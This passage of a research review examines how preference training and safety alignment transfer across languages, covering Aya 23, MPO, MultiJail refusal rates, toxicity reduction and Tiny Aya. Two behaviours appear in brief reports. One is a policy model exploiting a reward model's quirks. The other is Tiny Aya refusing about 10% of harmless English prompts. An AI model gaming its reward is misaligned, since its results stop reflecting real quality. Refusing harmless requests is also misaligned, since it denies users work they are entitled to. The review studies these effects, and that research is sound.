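It is less clear how many languages are enough. On Dolly, RLOO gained nothing from going beyond five, but on summaries its win rate rose from 65.1% with five languages to 70.7% with 23. DPO did slightly worse on summaries with ML-5 than with EN-1, although "RLHF Can Speak Many Languages" says that adding languages consistently improves on English-only training. The team tried only one set of five languages, so the benefit could come from the number of languages or from those particular ones.

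### Can a reward model judge a language it wasn't trained on?

Preferences can also transfer between languages through the reward model. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on human judgements in one language and used it to improve a model's answers in another. They tested summaries in six languages and dialogue in three. They used either reinforcement learning or best-of-*n*, in which they left the model unchanged, had it write up to 64 answers and kept the one the reward model scored highest.

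In English and Spanish, human judges preferred the new answers to the original model's in 52% to 71% of comparisons when the reward model was trained on a different language. Ties weren't allowed, so 50% means no change. The highest figure came from a Spanish reward model applied to English dialogue, where an English reward model reached 68%, but each figure is based on only 100 comparisons. With a language model as judge, best-of-*n* made summaries worse in four of the 30 language combinations, all with Russian or Vietnamese reward models applied to German or English.

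Using a reward model across languages also worked slightly better than first translating its training data into the target language, with average win rates of 58.8% and 57.5%. Wu and colleagues suggest that a reward model trained in the target language picks up quirks, such as favoring certain words, that a model writing in that language can exploit, and that a reward model from another language has fewer of these quirks. Their evidence is indirect, and translation errors could also explain the gap.

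English was usually a good source language for reward models, and for best-of-*n* summaries it was the best source for all six languages. Similarity between languages didn't predict how well a reward model transferred. In reinforcement learning, for example, English summaries gained most from the Vietnamese reward model. Hong, Lee and colleagues also found, in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, that English reward models beat those trained in the target language by 3% to 4% on average on Multilingual RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better answer.

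Dang and colleagues say that Wu and colleagues didn't study training on several source languages, but Wu and colleagues' paper does include one small test of this. In it, a reward model trained on English and German together did no better than one trained on English alone. This doesn't contradict the Aya result, because Wu and colleagues changed the reward model's training language while the model it judged always worked in the target language, whereas the Aya study kept the same reward model and changed the languages the model was trained in.

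### Building on English preferences

A model trained with DPO in English can act as a reward model for other languages. The algebra behind DPO implies that an answer's score is reflected in how much more probable training has made it. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, used this to label answers in Spanish, Russian, German and French. To score a Spanish answer, they paired it with the English version of the instruction, plus a line asking for a reply in Spanish. They then compared the answer's probability before and after English DPO and subtracted a penalty for length. They made a preference pair from the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten answers to each prompt, and ran two rounds of DPO on these pairs, with 3,000 prompts per language.

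The experiment started from a version of Llama 3 8B and measured length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 Turbo. The average win rate across the four non-English languages was 4.7% before any preference training, 11.0% after DPO in English alone and 17.5% after the two multilingual rounds. About half of the gain therefore came from English data.

That is much stronger transfer than English-only DPO achieved in the Aya study, perhaps because Llama had more room to improve. Before preference training, Llama scored 5.6% on the same test and Aya 23 8B scored 13.9%, averaged over the five languages including English. Yang's team also used different preference data, UltraFeedback, a public set of English pairs labelled by AI.

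Yang and colleagues also tried translating each answer into English before scoring it. In the four languages, these labels agreed with GPT-4o on 46% to 48% of pairs, which is no better than guessing. Labels from their own method agreed on 61% to 69%. This result adds to the doubts about Okapi, which also judged answers in English translation, although it used ChatGPT rather than this kind of reward.

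The method helped less in Swahili. In a separate experiment, two rounds raised the unadjusted win rate from 4.4% to 14.1% in Bengali and from 14.2% to 29.6% in Thai, but only from 3.4% to 6.3% in Swahili.

### When the model barely knows the language

Preference training can even make a model worse in a language it handles badly. In *Language Chain in Alignment*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on about 2,700 translated preference pairs in each of five languages, together with the English originals. They compared each trained model with a version that had only been instruction-tuned. With ordinary DPO, the trained models won 53% to 66% of comparisons in Chinese, Indonesian and Korean, but all three won only 25% to 47% in Swahili and Bengali.

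Their alternative, cross-lingual ranking preference optimization (CRPO), trains the model to compare answers across languages. For a Swahili prompt, it ranks the good Swahili answer first, then the good English one, the bad Swahili one and the bad English one. The loss covers every pair in this ranking and gives some pairs more weight than others. The model can use its better grasp of English to learn what makes an answer good, while ranking the good Swahili answer first trains it to reply in Swahili.

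| Model | Swahili: DPO win % | Swahili: CRPO win % | Bengali: DPO win % | Bengali: CRPO win % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 38.1 | 43.7 | 35.7 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 47.0 | 62.2 | 36.9 | 55.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.3 | 52.0 | 24.6 | 48.6 |

CRPO beat DPO in all six cases but did worse than instruction tuning alone in three of them. DPO had the same English pairs, so adding English data alone wasn't enough to protect the weaker languages. Lee and colleagues always trained on the target language too, so their results show how English can support a language's own data but don't cover unseen languages.

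A model may need only a small amount of data in the target language if training on other languages has prepared it to adapt. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* treats each language as a separate task. It looks for a model that does well after a further step of training in any one of the training languages, rather than the model that already does best across them. It then adapts that model to a new language with as few as 100 preference pairs. The paper reports win rates up to 33.4% better than those of standard methods given the same 100 pairs.

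### Transfer when answers can be checked

The broadest study of transfer between languages in reinforcement learning used rewards for correct answers, not preferred ones. Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Beyond English*, trained nine models of up to 8 billion parameters on logic, arithmetic and similar puzzles whose answers a program can check. They trained each model separately in each of 11 languages, and once on all 11 together. The table shows the average gain in accuracy, in percentage points, on new puzzles of the kinds used in training. These runs also gave a bonus for reasoning in English.

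| Tested language | Trained on that language | Trained on English | Best other language | Trained on all 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 25.6 | 21.8 | 24.6 (Spanish) | 23.2 |
| Chinese | 27.5 | 20.5 | 22.6 (Russian) | 23.1 |
| Telugu | 31.2 | 18.9 | 23.1 (Bengali) | 22.6 |
| Swahili | 32.2 | 17.3 | 20.5 (Telugu) | 20.7 |

Preference training in one language strongly improved the others in every case, and English was often not the best language to train on. Swahili and Telugu lost the most when training used another language instead of their own. Even the models trained on all 11 languages gained far less in Swahili than those trained on Swahili alone, probably because each language got only a small share of the training.

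This supports the Aya finding that reinforcement learning carries over between languages, but transfer may be easier for puzzles than for preferences, because a sum has the same correct answer in Swahili and French, while a preferred answer also has to be fluent and suit the reader.

Dobler and colleagues also found severe losses that would not have shown up on easier tests. After training in a single language, Qwen3-4B improved slightly on easy mathematics in other languages, but its accuracy on hard mathematics fell by an average of 20.7 points, to 18.1%. Training on English prompts mostly avoided the problem. Qwen3 models trained on Swahili or Telugu also did far worse on some tasks containing English text, except when tested in the language they had trained on. The team ran each experiment once. They also did not penalize the models for drifting from the starting model, and such a penalty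 might have limited the damage.

The Aya runs did use such a penalty. In the results by language for ML-23\*, RLOO improved on Aya 23 in all 23 languages, by margins from 7 points in French to 36 in Hindi. DPO improved on it in 22 languages and lost by 10.5 points in Spanish. That loss could be chance on 200 prompts, but an average over 23 languages would hide a real loss of that size.

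## How far does this amount to aligning a model in languages other than English?

Dang and colleagues aligned Aya 23 only in a limited sense. Their training made it more helpful and more fluent in 23 languages, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo, but they did not test whether it refuses dangerous requests, avoids abusive language or suits its users' values. Developers usually count all of these as part of alignment. Other researchers have tested some of them, and their results suggest that some kinds of safety carry over from English much more easily than others.

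### The finished model against its competitors

The team used the RLOO model trained on ML-23\* for comparisons with other companies' models. On average it won roughly 70% to 78% of comparisons with Gemma 1.1, Llama 3 and Mistral 0.3, though Aya 23 had already won over 60% without preference training. The paper's abstract presents these results and a 54.4% win rate over Aya 23 as if they came from one model, but the 54.4% comes from the ML-5 model.

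The averages hide large differences between languages. This table gives win and loss rates for six of the 23.

| Language | Gemma 1.1: win / loss % | Llama 3: win / loss % | Mistral 0.3: win / loss % |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53.0 / 39.5 | 37.5 / 59.0 | 36.5 / 57.5 |
| French | 60.5 / 33.5 | 46.0 / 48.5 | 58.0 / 36.5 |
| Spanish | 58.5 / 36.5 | 51.5 / 44.0 | 64.0 / 32.5 |
| Hindi | 62.5 / 30.5 | 78.0 / 15.5 | 94.5 / 3.0 |
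| Korean | 64.0 / 31.5 | 89.0 / 7.5 | 86.5 / 8.5 |
| Greek | 88.5 / 9.5 | 81.0 / 13.0 | 97.0 / 0.5 |

Aya lost only three of the 69 match-ups, to Llama 3 in English and French and to Mistral in English. The French loss is small enough to be due to chance, but the two English losses are not. Aya was clearly weaker than two of its three competitors in English, and its overall lead came from the other languages. The developers of those competitors had not claimed support for many languages, although people did use the models in many.

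Some of Aya's largest wins may be weak evidence that its answers were good. The judge's first rule was that an answer should be in the right language, so a good English reply to a Korean question could lose to a mediocre Korean one. The paper doesn't report how often the competitors replied in the wrong language. *Tiny Aya* (Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues, 2026), the report on a later family of small Cohere models, describes the same problem. An early version of the model won over 90% of comparisons with Gemma 3 4B in Welsh simply because it could write Welsh, however badly. Comparisons with the original Aya 23 are less affected, since both models can write all 23 languages, and are the better measure of what preference training achieved.

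The training changed average scores little on tests with fixed answers. On multilingual MMLU, DPO raised the average score from 48.2% to 48.5% and RLOO lowered it to 48.0%. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, the average over seven languages fell from 36.6% to 36.1% with DPO and to 35.1% with RLOO. Two-thirds of RLOO's net drop came from Spanish, where accuracy fell from 45.2% to 38.4%. MGSM has only 250 problems per language, so even the Spanish drop may be noise. The average of three common-sense tests changed by at most 0.2 points.

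### What the judge looked for

GPT-4 Turbo's four rules covered language, relevance, comprehensibility and fluency, but not harm. They hardly covered truth either, since they required only that an answer be "factually and semantically comprehensible", and a false statement can be comprehensible. Under these rules, fluent instructions for something dangerous could beat a refusal, because a refusal doesn't answer the request. This was unlikely to happen with the Dolly prompts, which are mostly everyday requests. Leaving out cultural references had also removed many of the questions on which people in different countries might prefer different answers.

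No native speakers ranked the training pairs or judged the results. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that the ShareGPT prompts come disproportionately from Western users, which could narrow the cultural viewpoints in the model's answers. They also note that the study's 23 languages are a tiny fraction of the world's 7,000 or so, although about half the world's population speaks at least one of them.

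The study also doesn't distinguish between dialects, so Arabic counts as a single language in its results. Training aimed at one local variety can be very effective. In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) trained SEA-Lion, a variant of Llama 3 8B, to produce less toxic text in Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. They reduced toxicity by 99% by combining fine-tuning on good answers with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization), a method related to DPO that learns from single answers labelled good or bad rather than from pairs.

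### Toxic language: English training carries over

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, used DPO to train models on 24,576 English pairs, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of the same prompt. They gave the models prompts in 17 languages that were likely to provoke abuse and sampled 25 short continuations of each. Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier, scored the continuations.

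For mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. This measure is strict, since 46.8% corresponds to only about 2.5% of continuations being toxic if each carries the same independent risk. The chance fell proportionally less for two larger models, from 56.8% to 23.2% for Aya 23 8B and from 64.2% to 20.1% for Llama 3 8B. Li and colleagues think this is because they trained the larger models with a method that uses fewer resources and adjusts under 2% of the parameters. The models' continuations also became somewhat less fluent by an automatic measure, and Aya 23's became less varied.

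Li and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the model. Part of each layer computes a sum

MLP(*x*) = Σ*j* *a*j *v*j

where *x* is the model's internal representation of the text so far, *a*j is how strongly neuron *j* responds to it, and *v*j is a fixed vector that makes certain next words more likely. They found vectors that promote toxic words in several languages at once, and the neurons attached to them respond to toxic prompts in many languages. English DPO reduces *a*j for these neurons, so the model adds less of the toxic vector whatever language it is writing. The vectors themselves stay in the model. Transfer was stronger for languages in which the model is good at matching sentences with their English translations. In mGPT it was weakest for Hindi, Korean and Czech.

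English-only DPO barely improved Aya 23's general answers in unseen languages. Avoiding abuse transferred better, perhaps because it depends on a fairly small set of shared neurons, whereas a helpful answer depends on many things at once. But the 17 languages tested are ones that Perspective API supports, which leaves out most languages with little data.

### Refusals: English needs help

Refusing a harmful request is harder to transfer to other languages than avoiding toxic words, because the model has to recognize what the user is asking for. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, reviewed 50 studies selected from about 1,500 and concluded that safety training in English doesn't transfer reliably. Safeguards tend to be weaker in languages with less training data. The review attributes this partly to uneven pretraining and a shortage of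 preference data from native speakers.

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, tried to use a model's English safety training as a guide for other languages. They measured how much more probable a model finds a safe answer *y*s than an unsafe answer *y*u, averaged over the length of each answer:

RG = (1/|*y*s|) log π(*y*s|*x*) − (1/|*y*u|) log π(*y*u|*x*)

For Llama 3.1 8B this "reward gap" was 1.58 in English, which means that a typical token of the safe answer was nearly five times as probable as a typical token of the unsafe one. In Swahili the gap was 0.05, so the model hardly distinguished between them. Multilingual reward gap optimization (MPO) then minimizes

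( β RG*t* − RG*d* )²

where RG*t* is the gap in the target language and RG*d* is the original model's gap in its dominant language, usually English. With β set to 1 for illustration, the Swahili loss starts at (0.05 − 1.58)² = 2.34 and reaches zero when the Swahili gap equals the English one. A second term keeps the model's internal representations of English close to what they were. DPO tries to widen the gap in each translated pair without reference to English, while MPO stops at a target that the model's own English behaviour supplies.

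Zhao and colleagues machine-translated 100 English safety pairs into six languages, making 700 in all. They tested the results on MultiJail, a public set of harmful prompts in several languages. On average over six languages including English, Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse 31.9% of the prompts before training, 14.7% after DPO and 6.0% after MPO. MPO's advantage was greatest in the languages with the least data. Two of the seven other preference methods they tried made the model less safe than it was before training. For Gemma 2 9B, DPO hardly changed the average failure rate of 11.0%, but MPO lowered it to 6.8%. Llama kept its general ability, with its multilingual MMLU score falling by 0.7 points and its mathematics score in six languages other than English rising from 40.1% to 44.7%.

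These failure rates overstate how often the models gave harmful help, because Zhao and colleagues counted anything other than a meaningful refusal as a failure, including irrelevant answers. Salamanca and colleagues count invalid and unsafe answers separately. On the Swahili prompts in MultiJail, 91% of answers from the small model Qwen3-4B were invalid and only 7% were unsafe. That model's immediate problem was that it couldn't hold a conversation in Swahili, and fixing that without safety training might make it more dangerous.

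### Harms that English data misses

MPO brings other languages up to the model's English standard, so it can't correct what the English standard overlooks. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) examined what that might be. The team, also from Cohere and Cohere For AI, paid native speakers of eight languages to write harmful prompts and label each harm as global or local. A question about how to kill oneself is a global harm. A Filipino prompt asking why the Badjao shouldn't go to school is a local harm, because to see the harm a reader has to know that the Badjao are an indigenous group whom the Philippine education system has left out. Of the 7,419 prompts, 34% were local, and the share varied by language from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino.

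Aakanksha and colleagues trained an earlier version of Aya 23 8B in the six of these languages that it supported. They took 100 of the human prompts per language and had Command R+ write variations on them. Command R+ and Aya 23 35B answered the variations, and GPT-4 chose the better answer. The main training set was 15% safety data and 85% general data.

Fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone cut harmful answers by 56.6%. Adding DPO, which learns from comparisons between answers, left the reduction at 54.7%, so it made the model no safer. The team favours DPO for its balance of safety and general quality, since the DPO model beat the starting model in 71% of comparisons on ordinary prompts.

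Training only on local harms reduced global harms by 77.8%, more than training on global harms did. This is encouraging for anyone collecting local data, because training on it does not seem to reduce general safety. Training on global harms helped less with local ones, which supports collecting local prompts.

Native speakers supplied the questions, but GPT-4 rated which answers were better and classified the final answers as harmful or harmless. The team checked the harm classifications against human judgements, but the training labels still reflect GPT-4's preferences about how to answer a question about the Badjao, which a Filipino reader may not share. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a related danger in Hausa, where a model recommended toxic local products as safe for people. A test translated from English would probably not include those products.

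### How far can the model judges be trusted?

Almost every result so far depends on a model's judgement, either as a reward or as a test score. Cohere's reward model scored 88.2 on RewardBench, the fourth-best result at the time, but RewardBench is in English. Multilingual RewardBench came out only after the study. For other languages, Dang and colleagues relied on the reward model's agreement with GPT-4 Turbo, but agreement can't reveal mistakes that both models make.

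Cohere's researchers have since become more cautious about using models as judges. Salamanca and colleagues acknowledge that model judges are biased and don't apply the same standards in every language, and they stopped using win rates to develop Tiny Aya. They argue that small changes in style can flip a verdict, and that a win rate shows only that one answer is better than another, not that either is good. They give the Welsh result as an example. Instead, they had GPT-4.1 score each answer from 1 to 7 for accuracy, instruction following, coherence and fluency, writing a reason before each score. They also measured how often a model replied in the wrong language. Separate measures like these would have been useful in the Aya study, which used a single overall verdict, though scoring fluency this way still relies on a model's judgment of what counts as fluent Yoruba.

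Safety scores are also harder to trust when the judge helped make the training data. Command A, another Cohere model, combined answers from several larger models into training examples for Tiny Aya, with instructions to keep only safe and helpful content. It then judged whether Tiny Aya's answers to MultiJail were safe. Tiny Aya's high score may therefore partly measure how closely it follows Command A.

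### What Cohere Labs did next

Preference training plays a much smaller part in Tiny Aya, which has 3.35 billion parameters and covers 70 languages. Salamanca and colleagues used a "minimal" round of it, only on the global model, to teach the model its name and its list of languages while maintaining safety. They kept the round short so that the model would retain its earlier training and be easy for others to adapt. Instruction tuning now does most of what the 2024 study used preference pairs for. To reduce translationese, for example, the team had large models rewrite some translated prompts to sound natural or refer to local life, then answer them in the target language.

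This shows that Cohere Labs no longer regarded a long round of preference training as essential for a multilingual model, but not that preference training had failed. Tiny Aya is less than half the size of Aya 23 8B, and its developers wanted a model that others could modify. They found that the models were safest in languages included in instruction tuning, which fits the *Prism* result that imitation alone made a model about as safe as DPO did.

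The team also released three regional models: Earth for Africa and West Asia, Fire for South Asia, and Water for Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. Each merges a regional model's parameters with those of the global one, so these releases still rely on training one model on all languages. Regional training alone had made instruction following and safety less consistent, and merging restored much of that consistency. The regional models' gains were mainly in translation from English, averaging 5.5 points for South Asian languages and 1.7 for African ones on ChrF, which measures overlap with a reference translation.

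The global model remained the safest, giving safe answers to 91.1% of MultiJail prompts on average and to at least 87.0% in every language. The regional models averaged 87.8% to 90.0% but scored only 77.5% to 82.9% in their worst languages. All four models also refused about 10% of harmless English prompts in another test, compared with 4% or less for competing models. The results favour a shared model with regional additions over separate regional models, at least at this size.

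Regional training did less for cultural knowledge. On NormAd, a test of everyday etiquette, at least one of the four Tiny Aya models beat Gemma 3 4B in 39 of 75 countries when the questions were in a local official language. If all five models were equally good, a Tiny Aya model should have come first in about 60. On BLEnD, a test of everyday local knowledge, the South Asian model made the largest gains over Gemma. Those gains were greatest in Nigeria and West Java, which are outside South Asia, so regional knowledge can't easily explain them. The models generally did better on both tests in English, even though the questions were about local customs.

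The study also has a gap in its coverage of dialects. The team created no group for the Americas, partly because it couldn't reliably distinguish Brazilian from European Portuguese with its data and tools.

Researchers also disagree about how evenly Tiny Aya performs across languages. In Salamanca and colleagues' tests of open-ended answers in 66 languages, its scores varied much less between languages than Gemma 3 4B's, with a standard deviation of 6.2 points against Gemma's 24.9. It also solved 39.2% of mathematics problems in African languages, against Gemma's 17.6%. But *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) found a strong skew towards the languages with the most data and poor results in those with little or a moderate amount. The two studies measure different abilities, and the later one includes languages that Tiny Aya doesn't support,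 such as Abkhaz. These differences may explain part of the disagreement, but they don't obviously explain the weak results in languages with a moderate amount of data.
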